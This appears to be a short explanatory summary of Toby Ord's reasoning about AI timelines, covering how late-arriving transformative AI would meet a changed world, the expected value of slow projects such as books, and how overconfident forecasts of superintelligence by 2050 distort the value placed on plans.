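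If transformative AI arrives late, the world will have changed by then. Ord points out that by 2035 the leading companies may have gone bankrupt after a crash, China may have built its own advanced chip industry, and high unemployment may have changed what voters will accept. He recommends relying less on plans that fit today's politics and companies, being more open to ideas that would not work yet, and spending less time on daily AI news.

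Slow projects can also be worthwhile. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have much effect, and that transformative AI has about a one in five chance of arriving within that time, so the risk of being too late reduces the book's expected value by only about a fifth. He guesses that an option that would be someone's best if AI timelines were ignored, but takes five to ten years to produce results, is still the best about half the time once timelines are considered, because it is often several times better than the next. Giving What We Can, a charity he helped start in 2009, now has more than 10,000 members.

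Overconfidence does the most damage to plans that are useful only if superintelligence arrives by 2050, or only if it doesn't. Someone who is 95% sure it will arrive by then gives a later arrival, or none, a 5% chance, while someone who is 75% sure gives it 25%. If a research programme or a pension reform would be useful only without superintelligence in 2050, the more confident planner will value it at a fifth of what the other does. If 75% is right, a planner who gives superintelligence by 2050 a 2% chance makes a larger mistake in the other direction, undervaluing preparations for it by a factor of more than 37.
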